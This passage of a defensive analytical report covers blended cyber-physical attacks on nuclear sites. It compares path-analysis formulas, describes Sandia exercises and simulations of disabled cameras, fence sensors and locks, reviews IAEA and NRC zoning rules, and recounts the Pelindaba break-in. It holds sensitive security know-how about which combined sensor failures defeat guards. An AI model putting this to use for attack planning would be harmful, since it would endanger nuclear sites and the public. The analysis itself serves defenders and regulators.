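| 200 s | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 400 s | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 400 s | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the bounding approach would lead the site to conclude that a blended attack is almost hopeless and that its real problem is the purely physical attack, with a PE of 0.65. But the attackers lose nothing by trying the computers first, and doing so lowers PE to 0.60. Gordon and Wyss concluded that attackers would ignore the networks at a site with weak physical security because the added complexity isn't worth it. That seems right only if a failed attempt leaves them worse off.

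A failed cyber attack may set off an alert, and the site might then post extra guards, repair the system or call the police. PE would then be higher than in the last column, and perhaps higher than for a physical attack with no cyber attempt. This depends on whether anyone notices the attempt, which neither formula includes.

### Treating the cyber attacker as another insider

*The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments*, by Snell and Rivers, includes that chance of discovery in the calculation. It treats the cyber attacker as another insider, who has or can gain access, authority and knowledge, and who can collude with outsiders or real insiders. Analysts can then reuse their existing methods for collusion and need less new training.

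Analysts start with the physical protection and look for critical elements, meaning those whose loss would push PE below what the regulator accepts. Some are obvious, such as the only communication link to an off-site response force. Analysts find others through path analysis or by asking which employee could do the most damage by helping outsiders. If a maintenance technician could disable several sensors at one junction box, a cyber attack on the box might have much the same effect. Cyber security experts then examine whether an attacker could defeat the critical elements through the computers.

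This order saves a lot of work, because nobody can analyze how every critical digital asset at a site might combine with every physical path. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its cyber inspections, it found as many as 2,500 of these assets at a single site, and its original approach required assessing 148 security controls for each.

Snell and Rivers divide the attack into a stealthy preparation phase and an overt phase:

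PE(total) = 1 − (1 − PDS) × (1 − PEO)

PDS is the chance that the site detects the preparations. PEO is the effectiveness of the protection during the overt attack, assuming that all of the preparations worked. The formula has the same form as Gordon and Wyss's, but PDS measures whether the site notices the attacker in the first phase, whereas their PEC is the chance of keeping the attacker out. If the network blocks an attacker without anyone noticing, the attacker can still attack the site physically. A discovered attacker is more likely to face a repaired system and alert guards, so counting discovery as a win is more reasonable, as long as the site acts on it. At Doel 4, two suspected sabotage attempts on pumps did not lead to measures that prevented the damage to the turbine weeks later.

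More preparation lowers PEO but gives the site more chances to notice. On the notional path, attackers could prepare by opening the inner door's lock, or by opening it and also blinding the outer sensors. Suppose that each of these preparations carries the same independent chance of discovery:

| Preparation | PEO | PE(total), 30% chance of discovery each | PE(total), 70% chance of discovery each |
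|---|---|---|---|
| Lock opened | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Lock opened and outer sensors blinded | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

At 30 percent, the attackers do better with both preparations, but at 70 percent they should stop after the lock, because the second preparation is more likely to expose them than to help. The better choice changes at about 56 percent. A site can therefore limit how much attackers dare to prepare by checking its alarm and access systems often, even if it can't keep every intruder out of them.

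Snell and Rivers also allow for more than one response. Plant operators have their own timeline, and an alarm counts as timely if it is early enough for either the guards or the operators. Suppose the saboteur on the notional path is attacking a pump, and operators can bring a backup into service within 100 seconds. With the inner door unlocked and the outer sensors unable to detect the saboteur, the alarm leaves 120 seconds. That is too little time for the guards but enough for the operators, so the simple formula now gives 0.90 instead of zero. EASI gives 0.60, because the operators have only 20 seconds to spare on average.

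### Can anyone estimate the chance of success?

Analysts can test a fence sensor a hundred times and count the alarms, but they have no comparable test for a network. Gordon and Wyss chose arbitrary PEC values from 0.10 to 0.90 to see how the formulas behaved. MacDonald and colleagues found that detection and delay data for cyber safeguards were not widely available. In the Sandia slides *Cyber-Physical Attack*, Hahn (2026) says that neither the likelihood of a cyber attack nor its chance of success can be assessed quantitatively.

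There is good reason to doubt that a PEC can be treated like a PD. Sensors miss intruders partly by chance, so a PD of 0.9 means that they would detect about nine in ten intrusions over many attempts. A flaw in a lock's software may work every time, but only for an attacker who knows about it. A PEC of 0.9 therefore mostly expresses the analyst's uncertainty about what the attacker knows, and it can suddenly become badly wrong if someone publishes the flaw.

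Wyss and colleagues try to estimate a cyber attack's probability of success as a range. They rate an adversary on six attributes, including cyber skills, patience and access to the system's design, and compare these with the strength of the site's passwords, monitoring and other controls. They then use rules written by experts to turn the comparison into the range. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, but the result still depends on the experts who wrote the rules.

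Analysts usually leave out the probability of the cyber attack and model only its effects. Hahn's team at Sandia assumes that the cyber attack has already degraded cameras, badge locks or perimeter sensors, then examines how the physical attack turns out. Evans, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities*, similarly ask whether a cyber attack removes a layer of security or only delays detection and engagement. The notional results for blinded sensors and open locks leave out the probability in the same way.

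Modeling only the effects of an attack is a sound way to find which systems should get the most protection. It can't provide an overall rating, because it gives an easy attack and a nearly impossible one the same weight. If analysts assume that every digital system has failed, almost any site will look indefensible, so someone still has to judge which combinations of failures are credible. Snell and Rivers would do this by reporting the attack's difficulty or cost separately, next to PE.

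The calculation can also be reversed to find how good the cyber protection would have to be. Suppose that a regulator requires a PE of 0.85, that guards always win if they arrive in time, and that attackers go in whether or not the cyber attack works. On the notional path, blinding the two outer sensors leaves PE at 0.85, so the site would just meet the requirement even if that attack always succeeded. A network that controlled the inner door's lock would have to keep out at least 65 percent of attackers, rising to 85 percent if it also controlled both sensors. Experts who can't say whether PEC is 0.7 or 0.9 may still be able to say whether a particular network could plausibly reach 0.85. If they doubt it, the site can separate the systems or fit the inner door with a lock that no computer controls.

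## What did simulations and exercises of combined attacks find?

Path calculations take the effects of a cyber attack as given and cover events only until the guards arrive. Exercises and combat simulations can also test whether people notice a problem with their alarms and who wins the fight that follows. Sandia has led most of this work, using mock or invented sites.

### An exercise with real guards

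In May 2023, Sandia and Canadian Nuclear Laboratories staged a combined attack on a mock nuclear site. In *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise*, Erdman, Rowland and colleagues (2023) say they believe it was the first exercise to fully integrate a cyber attack into a mock assault. Security and cyber security staff from Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear operator, defended the site without knowing the scenario.

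The site's security network had no connection to outside networks. According to Maccarone and colleagues, an insider bridged that gap, and a cyber team of three then took less than a week to gain control of cameras, entry control and the system's servers. The team used simple methods, and Maccarone and colleagues conclude that people had overestimated the difficulty of such an attack. One success isn't enough to estimate PEC, the chance that a network keeps attackers out. But it is evidence against assuming that isolation alone brings PEC close to 1, at least if the attackers have an insider.

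The intruders controlled the network but did not reach their target. Erdman and colleagues report that the guards began preparing for an incident about 75 minutes before the cyber security staff declared one. Both groups had heard about odd behavior in the entry system. The cyber staff kept returning to the wording of an alert, "unusual account login", which they had probably seen many times at their own plant. The guards described the problem as possible unauthorized access to the protected area. They checked video and work orders, and later locked down the entrance, accounted for everyone on site and asked for extra patrols. When the intruders broke in that afternoon, they got through the entrance and two doors before the guards stopped them.

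The defenders had therefore detected the preparations. Snell and Rivers count this separately from detection during the physical attack. Even the slower cyber staff declared an incident about three hours before the break-in, a gap that included a lunch break.

Erdman and colleagues attribute the difference in speed largely to security culture. The guards had been trained to assume that the threat was real, and they had an extra shift to sustain a heightened alert. The cyber staff worked weekday office hours, and the consequences of declaring an earlier incident had made them hesitant to declare another.

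Erdman and colleagues call the results anecdotal because they ran only one scenario. They also compressed an attack that might take months into a few hours. This probably helped the defenders, who saw the suspicious events close together and didn't have to stay alert for weeks or deal with repeated false alarms. Maccarone and colleagues judge the same exercise more harshly. They write that the defenders struggled and that nuclear facilities are not prepared for such attacks. Both accounts could be right if the network was easy to take over but the guards quickly suspected that it had been compromised.

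### All sixteen combinations

A live exercise can test only a few combinations of failures. To test more, Maccarone and colleagues used Dante, a Sandia program that simulates battles. In *Physical & Cyber Security Modeling Interfacing Through Dante and ARCADE*, Hahn (2024) explains that each simulated guard or attacker has goals and rules for pursuing them as conditions change. The two sides react to each other, so the same attack can end differently from run to run. The share of runs the defenders win is an estimate of system effectiveness (PE).

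The notional site is a small modular reactor, a compact type of power reactor. Six attackers with military training approach from the least defended side and win if they breach the hatch that leads to the reactor. Twelve armed officers defend the site, two of them in a patrol car, four in hardened towers and six inside the reactor building. The cyber attacker can disable any of four detection systems:

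- The fence sensors, which in this study include the cameras on the towers, cover the perimeter.
- The building cameras cover the outside of the reactor building and the room with the hatch.
- The door sensors cover the exterior and interior doors.
- The motion detectors cover the receiving bays, where deliveries enter the building.

The motion detectors can detect something but can't confirm that it's a threat, so when one goes off, one or more officers go to investigate. The cameras and door sensors can also confirm a threat, so their alarms send the officers inside the building to prepared defensive positions.

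Each system either works or fails completely, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Maccarone and colleagues ran 600 simulations of each. The defenders won the following shares:

| Cameras and fence sensors | Doors and motion detectors work | Motion detectors lost | Door sensors lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 97.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Cameras lost | 97.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
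| Fence sensors lost | 97.2% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Both lost | 65.2% | 64.8% | 16.8% | 16.2% |

(The study's discussion gives the wrong case number for two of the combinations. The figures here follow its list of cases, which agrees with its statistical analysis.)

The defenders won more than 96 percent of runs in 12 of the 16 combinations. In the other four, they had lost both the cameras and the fence sensors. Either of these systems was enough, even with the other three disabled. The motion detectors made almost no difference, perhaps because their alarms only send officers to investigate.

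With all four systems disabled, the defenders still won about one run in six. The simulated officers can see and hear attackers and report them by radio. A path calculation with every probability of detection (PD) set to zero would instead give a PE of zero.

### Why losing two systems is so much worse than losing one

If the fence sensors fail, the cameras on the outside of the building can still confirm the attack before anyone gets in. If those cameras fail, the fence sensors and tower cameras give an even earlier warning. If both fail, the first confirmed alarm comes from a door, as the attackers enter the building.

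Maccarone and colleagues measured this effect with logistic regression, a statistical method that works with odds, here the number of wins per loss. With nothing disabled, the defenders' odds are about 45 to 1. Losing the cameras multiplies the odds by 0.93, and losing the fence sensors multiplies them by 0.76. If the two effects simply combined, losing both systems would give:

45.2 × 0.93 × 0.76 ≈ 32

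Based on the separate effects of the two losses, the predicted odds of winning after losing both are 32 to 1, a win rate of 97 percent. The simulated odds were about 1.9 to 1, the 65 percent in the table. These odds are about 17 times worse than predicted, which makes the interaction between the two losses an odds ratio of about 0.06 (1.9 divided by 32).

An assessment that disabled one system at a time would have missed this. No single loss brought the win rate below 97 percent, so all four systems would have looked unimportant. By contrast, losing the cameras alone did serious harm in the model by Tavares and colleagues, which had almost no other timely detection.

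### The door sensors that made things worse

The defenders did slightly better without the door sensors, as long as the cameras or the fence sensors still worked. With everything else intact, disabling the door sensors raised the defenders' win rate from 97.8 to 99.5 percent. That drop from 13 losses to 3 per 600 runs might be chance, but all six such comparisons in the table go the same way. Across all six, the defenders lost about 90 of 3,600 runs with the door sensors working and 25 of 3,600 without them, so the effect is very probably real within the simulation.

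Maccarone and colleagues suspect that the officers' programmed response is the cause. A door alarm has a high priority, so the officers rush to contain the threat and expose themselves to fire. The alarm also overrides any earlier order triggered by the cameras outside the building, which may pull officers out of good positions.

Path formulas can't produce this result, because adding a sensor never lowers PI. Adding a sensor can lower PE because PE also depends on what the guards do after the alarm.

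Removing the door sensors would still be a mistake, because they provide the best remaining warning once the cameras and fence sensors are gone. Losing them too cuts the win rate from 65 to 17 percent. Maccarone and colleagues instead recommend re-examining the officers' tactics.

### From win rates to a design rule

Maccarone and colleagues used these results to design a defensive cybersecurity architecture, which assigns each system to a computer security level and zone. The level sets how strictly the site protects a system. An attacker who gets into one system may be able to control the others in its zone.

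Their main rule is that cameras and fence sensors must not share a zone. Both get the higher of two security levels. Door sensors and motion detectors get the lower level and can share a third zone, because losing both did no harm while the other systems worked.

In the simulations, the defenders still win at least 97 percent of runs if a cyber attacker gets into only one of the three zones. If all four systems were on one undivided network, a single intrusion could reduce the defenders' win rate to 16 percent.

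There is a strong case for separate zones but a weaker one for the security levels. Maccarone and colleagues rate the cameras and fence sensors as more critical because losing either one lowers the defenders' odds. But losing the cameras caused only about one extra defeat in 600 runs, and losing the fence sensors about four, differences that could easily be due to chance. The interaction between the two systems is a better reason to protect them strictly.

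Losing the door sensors together with the cameras and fence sensors had a statistically significant effect beyond what the smaller combinations predicted, which is also a reason to protect the door sensors more. Maccarone and colleagues left this interaction out of their design rules because the three systems did not share a security level. Their design keeps the door sensors in a separate zone, but with weaker protection. Attackers who could get into both of the stricter zones could presumably get into this one easily.

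### How far the Dante results reach

Maccarone and colleagues warn against using their example as a design recommendation. They simulated one site, and a different building, sensor layout or response plan could change the results significantly. They also assumed perfect communication between the officers, the alarm station and the commander. A cyber attack that cut those links might make even a working fence sensor useless.

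Maccarone and colleagues assumed that the simulated defenders never learn a cyber attack is under way, because there is too little evidence about how people would behave if they knew. Guards might become more vigilant, or they might hesitate in case an alarm was a distraction. In the 2023 exercise, suspicion clearly helped. Training may eventually provide more evidence. *How Hollywood-style 'break in' rooms are securing the future of nuclear* (Lusk, 2026) describes a mock surveillance system at Idaho National Laboratory, where participants learn to check the display against what is actually happening.

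The attackers also follow the same general plan in every combination. Real attackers who had disabled a system would probably choose a route that took advantage of the loss, so some of the win rates near 100 percent may be too high.

Finally, the study covers only attacks on detection. The systems' relative importance could be very different if a cyber attack also affected delay or response. In Moosir's study of a microreactor, an even smaller type of reactor, losing door readers and fence sensors had little effect on the attack, and losing cameras had a moderate effect. The severe effects came from losing hydraulic vehicle barriers, which delay attackers, and remotely operated weapons, which are part of the armed response.

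### Long tasks and strong barriers

Tabletop exercises have tested cyber attacks on delay as well as detection. In the 2025 exercise by Evans and colleagues, specialists from Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory played out four attacks on a fictional site with three small reactors. The cyber attacks disabled or falsified cameras and radar, and in some scenarios also gave the attackers false credentials. The guards won all four scenarios, although they generally learned of the attack only when the attackers opened fire or set off explosives.

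Evans and colleagues credit the physical design. Guards in hardened towers could see and fire without the network, and metal grating cages around the reactor building doors kept the attackers exposed while they tried to break in. The cyber attacks delayed detection but did not disable these last layers of defense.

The teams also replayed the third scenario with staff monitoring the security network for intrusions, which Evans and colleagues say is rare at nuclear plants. The staff noticed the cyber attack early and warned the guards, who engaged the attackers just after they breached the outer fence. The defenders avoided losing the officer and tower they had lost in the original version.

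The defenders' four wins out of four are less certain than they sound. The teams simulated each exchange of fire 100 times, and if a person was neutralized in at least 60 percent of the simulations, they treated that outcome as certain for the rest of the exercise. If the defenders needed to win three exchanges in a row, each with a 60 percent chance, their real chance of winning all three would be 0.6³, or 22 percent, but the exercise would record a win. The attackers also had only about an hour to plan each attack. Evans and colleagues think the attackers might have got into a reactor building in the third scenario with more time for reconnaissance and planning.

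In April 2026, Hahn presented a further series of tabletop exercises on three reactor designs. At each site, five attackers had the support of a cyber attacker and an insider who supplied door codes. The cyber attack could blind the cameras, remove the delay from badge-operated locks or disable the fence sensors. The teams tried these effects singly, in pairs and all together:

| Design | Officers | Outcome |
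|---|---|---|
| Integral pressurized-water reactor | 7 | Defenders won against every combination |
| Microreactor | 3 | Attackers could win by using a distraction, possibly without a cyber attack |
| Small modular reactor | 12 | Defenders won against each single effect, but lost to two of the three pairs and to all three effects together |

(The officer numbers leave out the team leader and the alarm station operator at each site.)

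The small modular reactor had the most officers, but it was the only site where the outcome depended mainly on the cyber attack. Seven officers were enough to defend the pressurized-water reactor because the attackers needed about 83 minutes to complete their tasks. The officers also had hardened positions and gun ports, so the attackers had to defeat the entire defense team first. The attackers lost even when the teams assumed an undetected entry into the building.

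Path analysis helps explain why a site depends less on its alarms when an attacker's tasks take longer. If guards needed 200 seconds to respond, as on the notional path used earlier, an alarm 79 minutes into an 83-minute attack would still be timely. A cyber attacker would have to keep the guards unaware for almost the entire attack, while people were breaking through doors. But a saboteur on the notional path needs only 490 seconds in total, so blinding a few sensors for a few minutes can be enough to prevent timely detection.

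At the microreactor, the attackers won if they could lure the alarm station operator outside. A cyber attack improved their chances, but they might not need one, depending on the local rules for using force. Adding cages to the doors made the attackers lose. The site has so few officers that it depends heavily on delaying attackers until outside help arrives.

At the small modular reactor, the attackers reached the target after two of the three single cyber effects, but the guards defeated them at the target. Two pairs of effects could let the attackers win. Both pairs probably included disabling the fence sensors, since Hahn notes that the guard towers gave little advantage without them. If so, this site would need to separate its fence sensors from both the badge-operated locks and the cameras. The rule from the Dante study would not have been enough, because that study did not include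 disabled locks. Hahn expects a defensive cybersecurity architecture to make a successful attack on this site much less likely.

Hahn gives a single outcome for each combination, so readers can't tell a narrow win from a comfortable one. More simulations in Dante could show the difference. The program can now represent defeated door locks and manipulated access rights as well as disabled sensors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Defensive Cyber Security Architecture* (2026) lists this kind of simulation data as a possible basis for designing the zones of physical protection systems. Sandia planned to start work on reports about the tabletop exercises and the new simulations in June and July 2026, but neither report seems to have been published by early December.

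## What do the IAEA and national regulators ask for?

The zones in Sandia's simulated reactor follow a scheme from the IAEA, whose guidance is not binding. The IAEA writes "should" where member states agree that a measure, or an equivalent one, is necessary. Operators have to take the measure only if their state requires it in a law, regulation or license. States that have joined the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material do have a legal duty to protect material and facilities, and the guidance helps them meet it.

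The IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection, known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, date from 2011. Paragraph 4.10 is a single sentence. It asks for protection of the computer systems used for physical protection, nuclear safety and material accounting against compromise, such as cyber attack, manipulation or falsification. The protection should match the state's threat assessment or design basis threat. Several more detailed guides explain how to do this:

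- The IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (No. 42-G, 2021) deals with national programs. It asks each state to maintain a computer security strategy, and it recognizes that attackers may combine cyber attacks with physical access and insiders.
- The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (No. 17-T, revised in 2021) explains how a site can rank its functions and divide its computers into levels and zones.
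- *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (No. 33-T, 2018) covers the systems that monitor and control the plant itself, such as those that shut down a reactor.
- The IAEA's guide to design basis threats (No. 10-G, revised in 2021) includes computer skills in the state's description of the adversary.

Operators then adapt the state's description to their own site. The IAEA asks them to consider blended attacks, insiders, and separate attackers whose actions have a combined effect even though they aren't cooperating.

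If a scenario could end in the theft of nuclear material or an unacceptable release of radioactivity, operators should assume its likelihood is 1. They then don't have to estimate a cyber attack's chance of success.

### Functions, levels and zones

Under the IAEA's method, the operator starts by listing every function the site has to perform, such as detecting intruders or cooling the reactor, before considering its computers. The operator ranks the functions by how bad the consequences would be if an attacker interfered, and each function gets a computer security level. The IAEA's example has five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. A computer system takes on the level of the function it performs, or of the most important one if it performs several.

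The operator then groups systems of the same level into zones, and one level can have many zones. Firewalls, filters or one-way links control the data that crosses a zone's boundary, and locked rooms or cabinets control physical access. This arrangement is the site's defensive computer security architecture.

The IAEA lists detecting intruders at a critical detection point as an example of an important security function, so an operator needs path analysis to rank its security functions properly. On the hypothetical path used earlier, the critical detection point is normally the inner door, but it moves to the building door if a cyber attacker opens the inner door's lock. An operator who gave strict protection only to the inner door's sensor could lose the building door's alarm, which matters most in such a blended attack.

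The IAEA also ranks the ways a compromised system might behave by seriousness. The worst is a change that nobody detects, followed by strange behavior that operators can see, and then plain failure.

### An alarm system, an access-control system and an office network

Suppose that the notional site has three systems to assign. The alarm system includes the sensors, the cameras and the operators' display. The access-control system runs the badge readers and electronic locks. The office network handles email and personnel records. Using the criteria in the IAEA's examples, the operator might assign them as follows:

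| System | Level | Zone | Effect of a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm system | 2 | A | Could degrade physical protection |
| Access-control system | 2 | B | Could degrade physical protection |
| Office network | 4 or 5 | C | No direct effect on safety or physical protection |

(The IAEA puts office computers at level 4 in one example and level 5 in another.)

In these examples, Level 1 is for systems whose compromise could harm people outside the site, such as the emergency reactor shutdown system. An operator could argue that the alarm system also belongs in Level 1, because suppressing every alarm reduces the probability of interruption (PI) on the notional path to zero. The IAEA allows strict levels for systems that have no safety role but are critical to preventing severe consequences.

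The alarm and access-control systems have the same level, but there is good reason to put them in separate zones. An attacker who controlled only the access-control system could unlock the inner door, but the alarms would still work. If both systems were in the same zone, the attacker might also suppress the alarms.

Separate zones don't help if the attacker gets into the alarm system's zone. The operator could limit the damage by splitting the alarm system itself, much as the Dante study did by keeping cameras and fence sensors apart. This may be hard in practice. The IAEA notes that a single physical protection system may perform several functions because separate products aren't available.

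### The rule for traffic between zones

Data may generally flow from a stricter level to a less strict one, but not back. Otherwise, an attacker who took over an office computer could use the connection to reach the alarms. In the IAEA's example, the rules become looser from level 1 to level 5:

| Level | Network traffic allowed | Remote maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outward only | No |
| 2 | Outward to level 3; inward only for necessary acknowledgments or controlled signals | No |
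| 3 | Limited traffic with level 4 through a security gateway; no Internet | Case by case |
| 4 | Authorized traffic through a security gateway; no Internet | Yes, with controls |
| 5 | Internet, with protective measures | Yes, with controls |

A site can use a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. The IAEA also advises against any direct path through several zones, so the alarm system shouldn't have its own link to the office network.

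Suppose a manager in the office wants a weekly count of badge entries. The access-control system can send the count outward to a level 3 system, which passes it on through a gateway. But an instruction from the personnel department to cancel a dismissed employee's badge would have to travel inward, from level 4 or 5 to level 2. The office network can't send it, so someone with access to zone B has to make the change there.

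This is inconvenient, and the old badge keeps working until someone makes the change. But if the office network could cancel badges, it could probably issue them too, and an attacker might then need only an office computer to get a working badge.

A stricter IAEA example forbids any wired, wireless or portable connection between office computers and levels 1 to 3, so staff would have to deliver even the weekly count on paper.

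Zones A and B may also need to exchange data, for instance so that the alarm system doesn't treat an employee with a valid badge as an intruder. A filter between the zones could let through only the necessary messages.

All of these rules protect systems that have to keep working correctly. For systems that only manage secrets, the IAEA reverses the direction of data flow, so sensitive information may enter a restricted network but not leave it. A site's security plan needs this second kind of protection, and model weights would too if the main worry is that someone will copy them.

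### What the IAEA asks about blended attacks

Levels and zones make a cyber attack harder, but they don't show whether the guards would still arrive in time if one succeeded. The IAEA addresses this in its guide *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (No. 49-T), published in July 2025 after circulating for years as a draft called NST029.

The IAEA now states that a comprehensive evaluation should include blended attacks. Evaluators should first examine the physical protection system's computer network separately for weaknesses. They should then test scenarios in which an attacker has already compromised the network, either as part of an open assault or with an insider's help. For example, they might simulate false camera images or alarm data reaching the central alarm station unnoticed.

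The aim is to find how a cyber attack would affect the whole protection system. If the effect is too great, the operator should add physical measures and procedures so that the site doesn't depend on one layer. The cyber attack may come long before, just before, or after the physical attack.

The second step is necessary because a list of network flaws doesn't show how much each one matters. On the notional path, blinding the two outer sensors does fairly little harm by itself, but a great deal if an insider has also unlocked the inner door. The operator could then fit a second lock that no single insider can open.

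The guidance on blended attacks takes up two paragraphs of a 130-page guide, gives no formula or minimum score, and leaves the assessment of computer security to other publications. In *Computer Security Techniques*, the IAEA suggests mapping the possible routes of a cyber attack and checking that each attack would fail, or that the site would detect it and respond before the attacker reached the objective. This applies the timely detection test to a network. The IAEA also suggests rating the whole program by its lowest effectiveness against any credible attack, much as path analysis rates a site by its worst path.

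Analysts can calculate PI for a physical path, but the IAEA noted in 2021 that there was no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risks of this kind. Most assessments of computer security use ratings such as high, medium and low. An evaluator who follows both guides will therefore have to combine a calculated figure for the guards' response with a rating of the network that rests on judgment.

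### The US rules and critical digital assets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a binding cyber security rule since 2009. The rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires nuclear power plant operators to provide "high assurance" that their computers and networks are adequately protected against cyber attacks up to and including the design basis threat. It covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and support systems whose compromise could harm these functions.

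The computers and digital devices that matter to these functions are called critical digital assets. They range from a server in the alarm station to a single digital instrument. *Regulatory Guide 5.71*, which the NRC issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, describes one acceptable way to protect them. It combines a defensive architecture with a long list of security controls, such as rules on passwords, logging and portable devices.

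The list was a heavy burden. A single site could have as many as 2,500 critical digital assets with 148 controls to assess for each, or 370,000 assessments in total, many of them for devices that could do little harm.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wrote a method for grading the assets, which the NRC accepted. Assets whose compromise would directly harm safety or security still get the most detailed assessment. Others need only a baseline set of controls, for instance because staff would notice a compromise and make up for it before it did harm. This again amounts to timely detection, with plant staff responding instead of guards.

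The NRC's defensive architecture resembles the IAEA's but numbers its levels in the opposite direction. In *Regulatory Guide 5.71*, levels run from 0 to 4, and level 4 is the strictest. Critical digital assets for safety and security belong there, and data may flow out of level 4 but not into it. The three systems at the notional site would have these levels:

| System | IAEA examples | NRC guide |
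|---|---|---|
| Alarm system | 2 | 4 |
| Access-control system | 2 | 4 |
| Office network | 4 or 5 | Probably 2 or lower |

"Level 4" can therefore mean an alarm system in the United States and an office network in a country that follows the IAEA's example. A supplier that sells in both countries needs to know which scheme each customer uses. In RAND's security levels for model weights, discussed later in this report, higher numbers mean stronger protection, as in the American scheme.

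### New rules for advanced reactors

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the rules as optional, less prescriptive than the existing ones, and better suited to designs that differ from today's water-cooled reactors.

Part 53 came with a new cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.110. It applies only to operators who hold a Part 53 license and choose to use it. Their cyber security program must be "commensurate with the potential consequences" of a cyber attack, up to and including the design basis threat. If a small reactor could release very little radioactivity even after a successful attack, its operator should be able to justify a smaller program. Sandia National Laboratories calls this a performance-based approach.

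The new rule requires "reasonable assurance" of protection, while the 2009 rule requires "high assurance". The NRC's commissioners told their staff in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same level of regulation. More importantly, under the new rule operators start from the consequences of an attack, instead of listing every important device and then grading the list.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed taking its security rules further in this direction. The agency said its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would replace decades-old prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework and reduce unnecessary burdens. The proposal followed a May 2025 executive order that called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past.

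The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disagrees. It argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let plant owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists, and that the real purpose is to save the owners money.

### A list of controls or a test against the threat?

This dispute is partly about how a regulator should judge a site. In a prescriptive approach, the state specifies the security measures and inspectors check whether they are in place, for example by measuring a fence, reading the entry logs or asking whether the alarm station has backup power. In a performance-based approach, the state specifies how well the site must protect itself against the design basis threat, and the operator shows through analysis, simulations and exercises that it can.

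Prescriptive evaluation, which checks a site against a list of requirements, takes less time and expertise than performance-based evaluation, and two inspectors should reach the same answer. The IAEA considers it good for establishing compliance but limited for establishing whether the protection works. The agency suggests using it for targets whose loss would have lower consequences, and a performance-based or combined approach for the others.

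A list of controls can miss combined failures like the one the Dante study found. A site could apply every control to its cameras and fence sensors and still connect them to the same network, where a single intrusion could disable both. A rule about zones would catch this mistake, but somebody first had to run the simulations to learn that the rule was needed.

A performance test can find such combinations, and it lets operators spend money where it makes the most difference. But it costs more and is easier to get wrong. The operator often does the analysis, and the regulator needs staff who can recognize bad assumptions when they review it. An operator who wants to save money has a reason to choose optimistic detection probabilities or response times. The Union of Concerned Scientists' worry about cost-cutting is therefore reasonable, but flexible rules don't have to be weak if the regulator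 has enough skilled staff and tests the results independently.

A list of required measures is easier to justify for cyber security than for fences and guards, because cyber performance is much harder to measure. An inspector can at least confirm that a data diode is in place and that nobody can maintain the alarm server remotely.

The best approach is probably to combine prescriptive requirements with performance tests. The IAEA recommends checking the prescriptive requirements first and fixing any failures before running expensive tests, because testing a site with known faults won't give reliable results. For blended attacks, it also makes sense to use path analysis earlier, to decide which systems need the strictest requirements.

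The notional site, for example, could still meet a required system effectiveness of 0.85 after losing both outer sensors to a cyber attack, but not after losing the inner door's lock. If a list gave all three devices the same controls, the site would spend too much effort on the sensors and perhaps too little on the lock.

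## What did the break-ins at Pelindaba and Y-12 show?

Estimates of detection probabilities and response times come mostly from tests, drills and expert judgment, because real attacks on nuclear sites are rare. Two break-ins show how these estimates can go wrong. In November 2007, armed men got into Pelindaba, South Africa's main nuclear research center. In July 2012, three peace activists reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Both sites had fences, alarms, cameras and guards, and both held enough highly enriched uranium for many bombs. Neither group stole any uranium.

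### Four gunmen at Pelindaba

South Africa built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and later dismantled them. Their uranium is now in a basement vault at Pelindaba. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization, reports that the vault holds about 485 pounds (220 kilograms) in a form that could go directly into a weapon, far more than the amount that requires the strictest category of protection.

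Shortly after midnight on November 8, four armed men cut through the perimeter fence. According to CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?*, they chose a ravine hidden from guards on the perimeter road, and one of them spent about 20 minutes getting under the electric wires. He then went straight to a control box, where he disabled alarms, cut the link to the security office and turned off part of the fence.

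The men walked three-quarters of a mile to the emergency control center, where staff monitor alarms. Zenko says in *A Nuclear Site Is Breached* (2007) that they spent 45 minutes inside the site undetected. At about the same time, a second armed group tried to get in elsewhere along the perimeter and fled after exchanging fire with security staff.

The gunmen probably didn't expect a fight at the control center. The supervisor scheduled for that night used a wheelchair, but had swapped shifts with Ria Meiring, who brought her dog and her fiancé, Anton Gerber, an off-duty emergency officer. The dog barked, and either Gerber (according to CBS News) or Meiring (according to the Center for Public Integrity) phoned for help as the men burst in. The men shot Gerber in the chest, but he survived. They fled and left behind a computer they had taken.

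| Stage at Pelindaba | Detection | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | A camera recorded the men, but nobody reported them | About 20 minutes for one man to get under the wires | None |
| Walk to the control center | None | Three-quarters of a mile on foot | None |
| Control room | A barking dog and a phone call | A struggle with Gerber | Security arrived after the gunmen had fled |

The response time is in dispute. CBS News saw a phone log that showed security arrived 24 minutes after the call, although the security office was three minutes away. Rob Adam, then chief executive of Necsa, the state corporation that runs Pelindaba, first told CBS News that it took "a couple of minutes". When pressed, he said only that it was somewhat less than 24 minutes.

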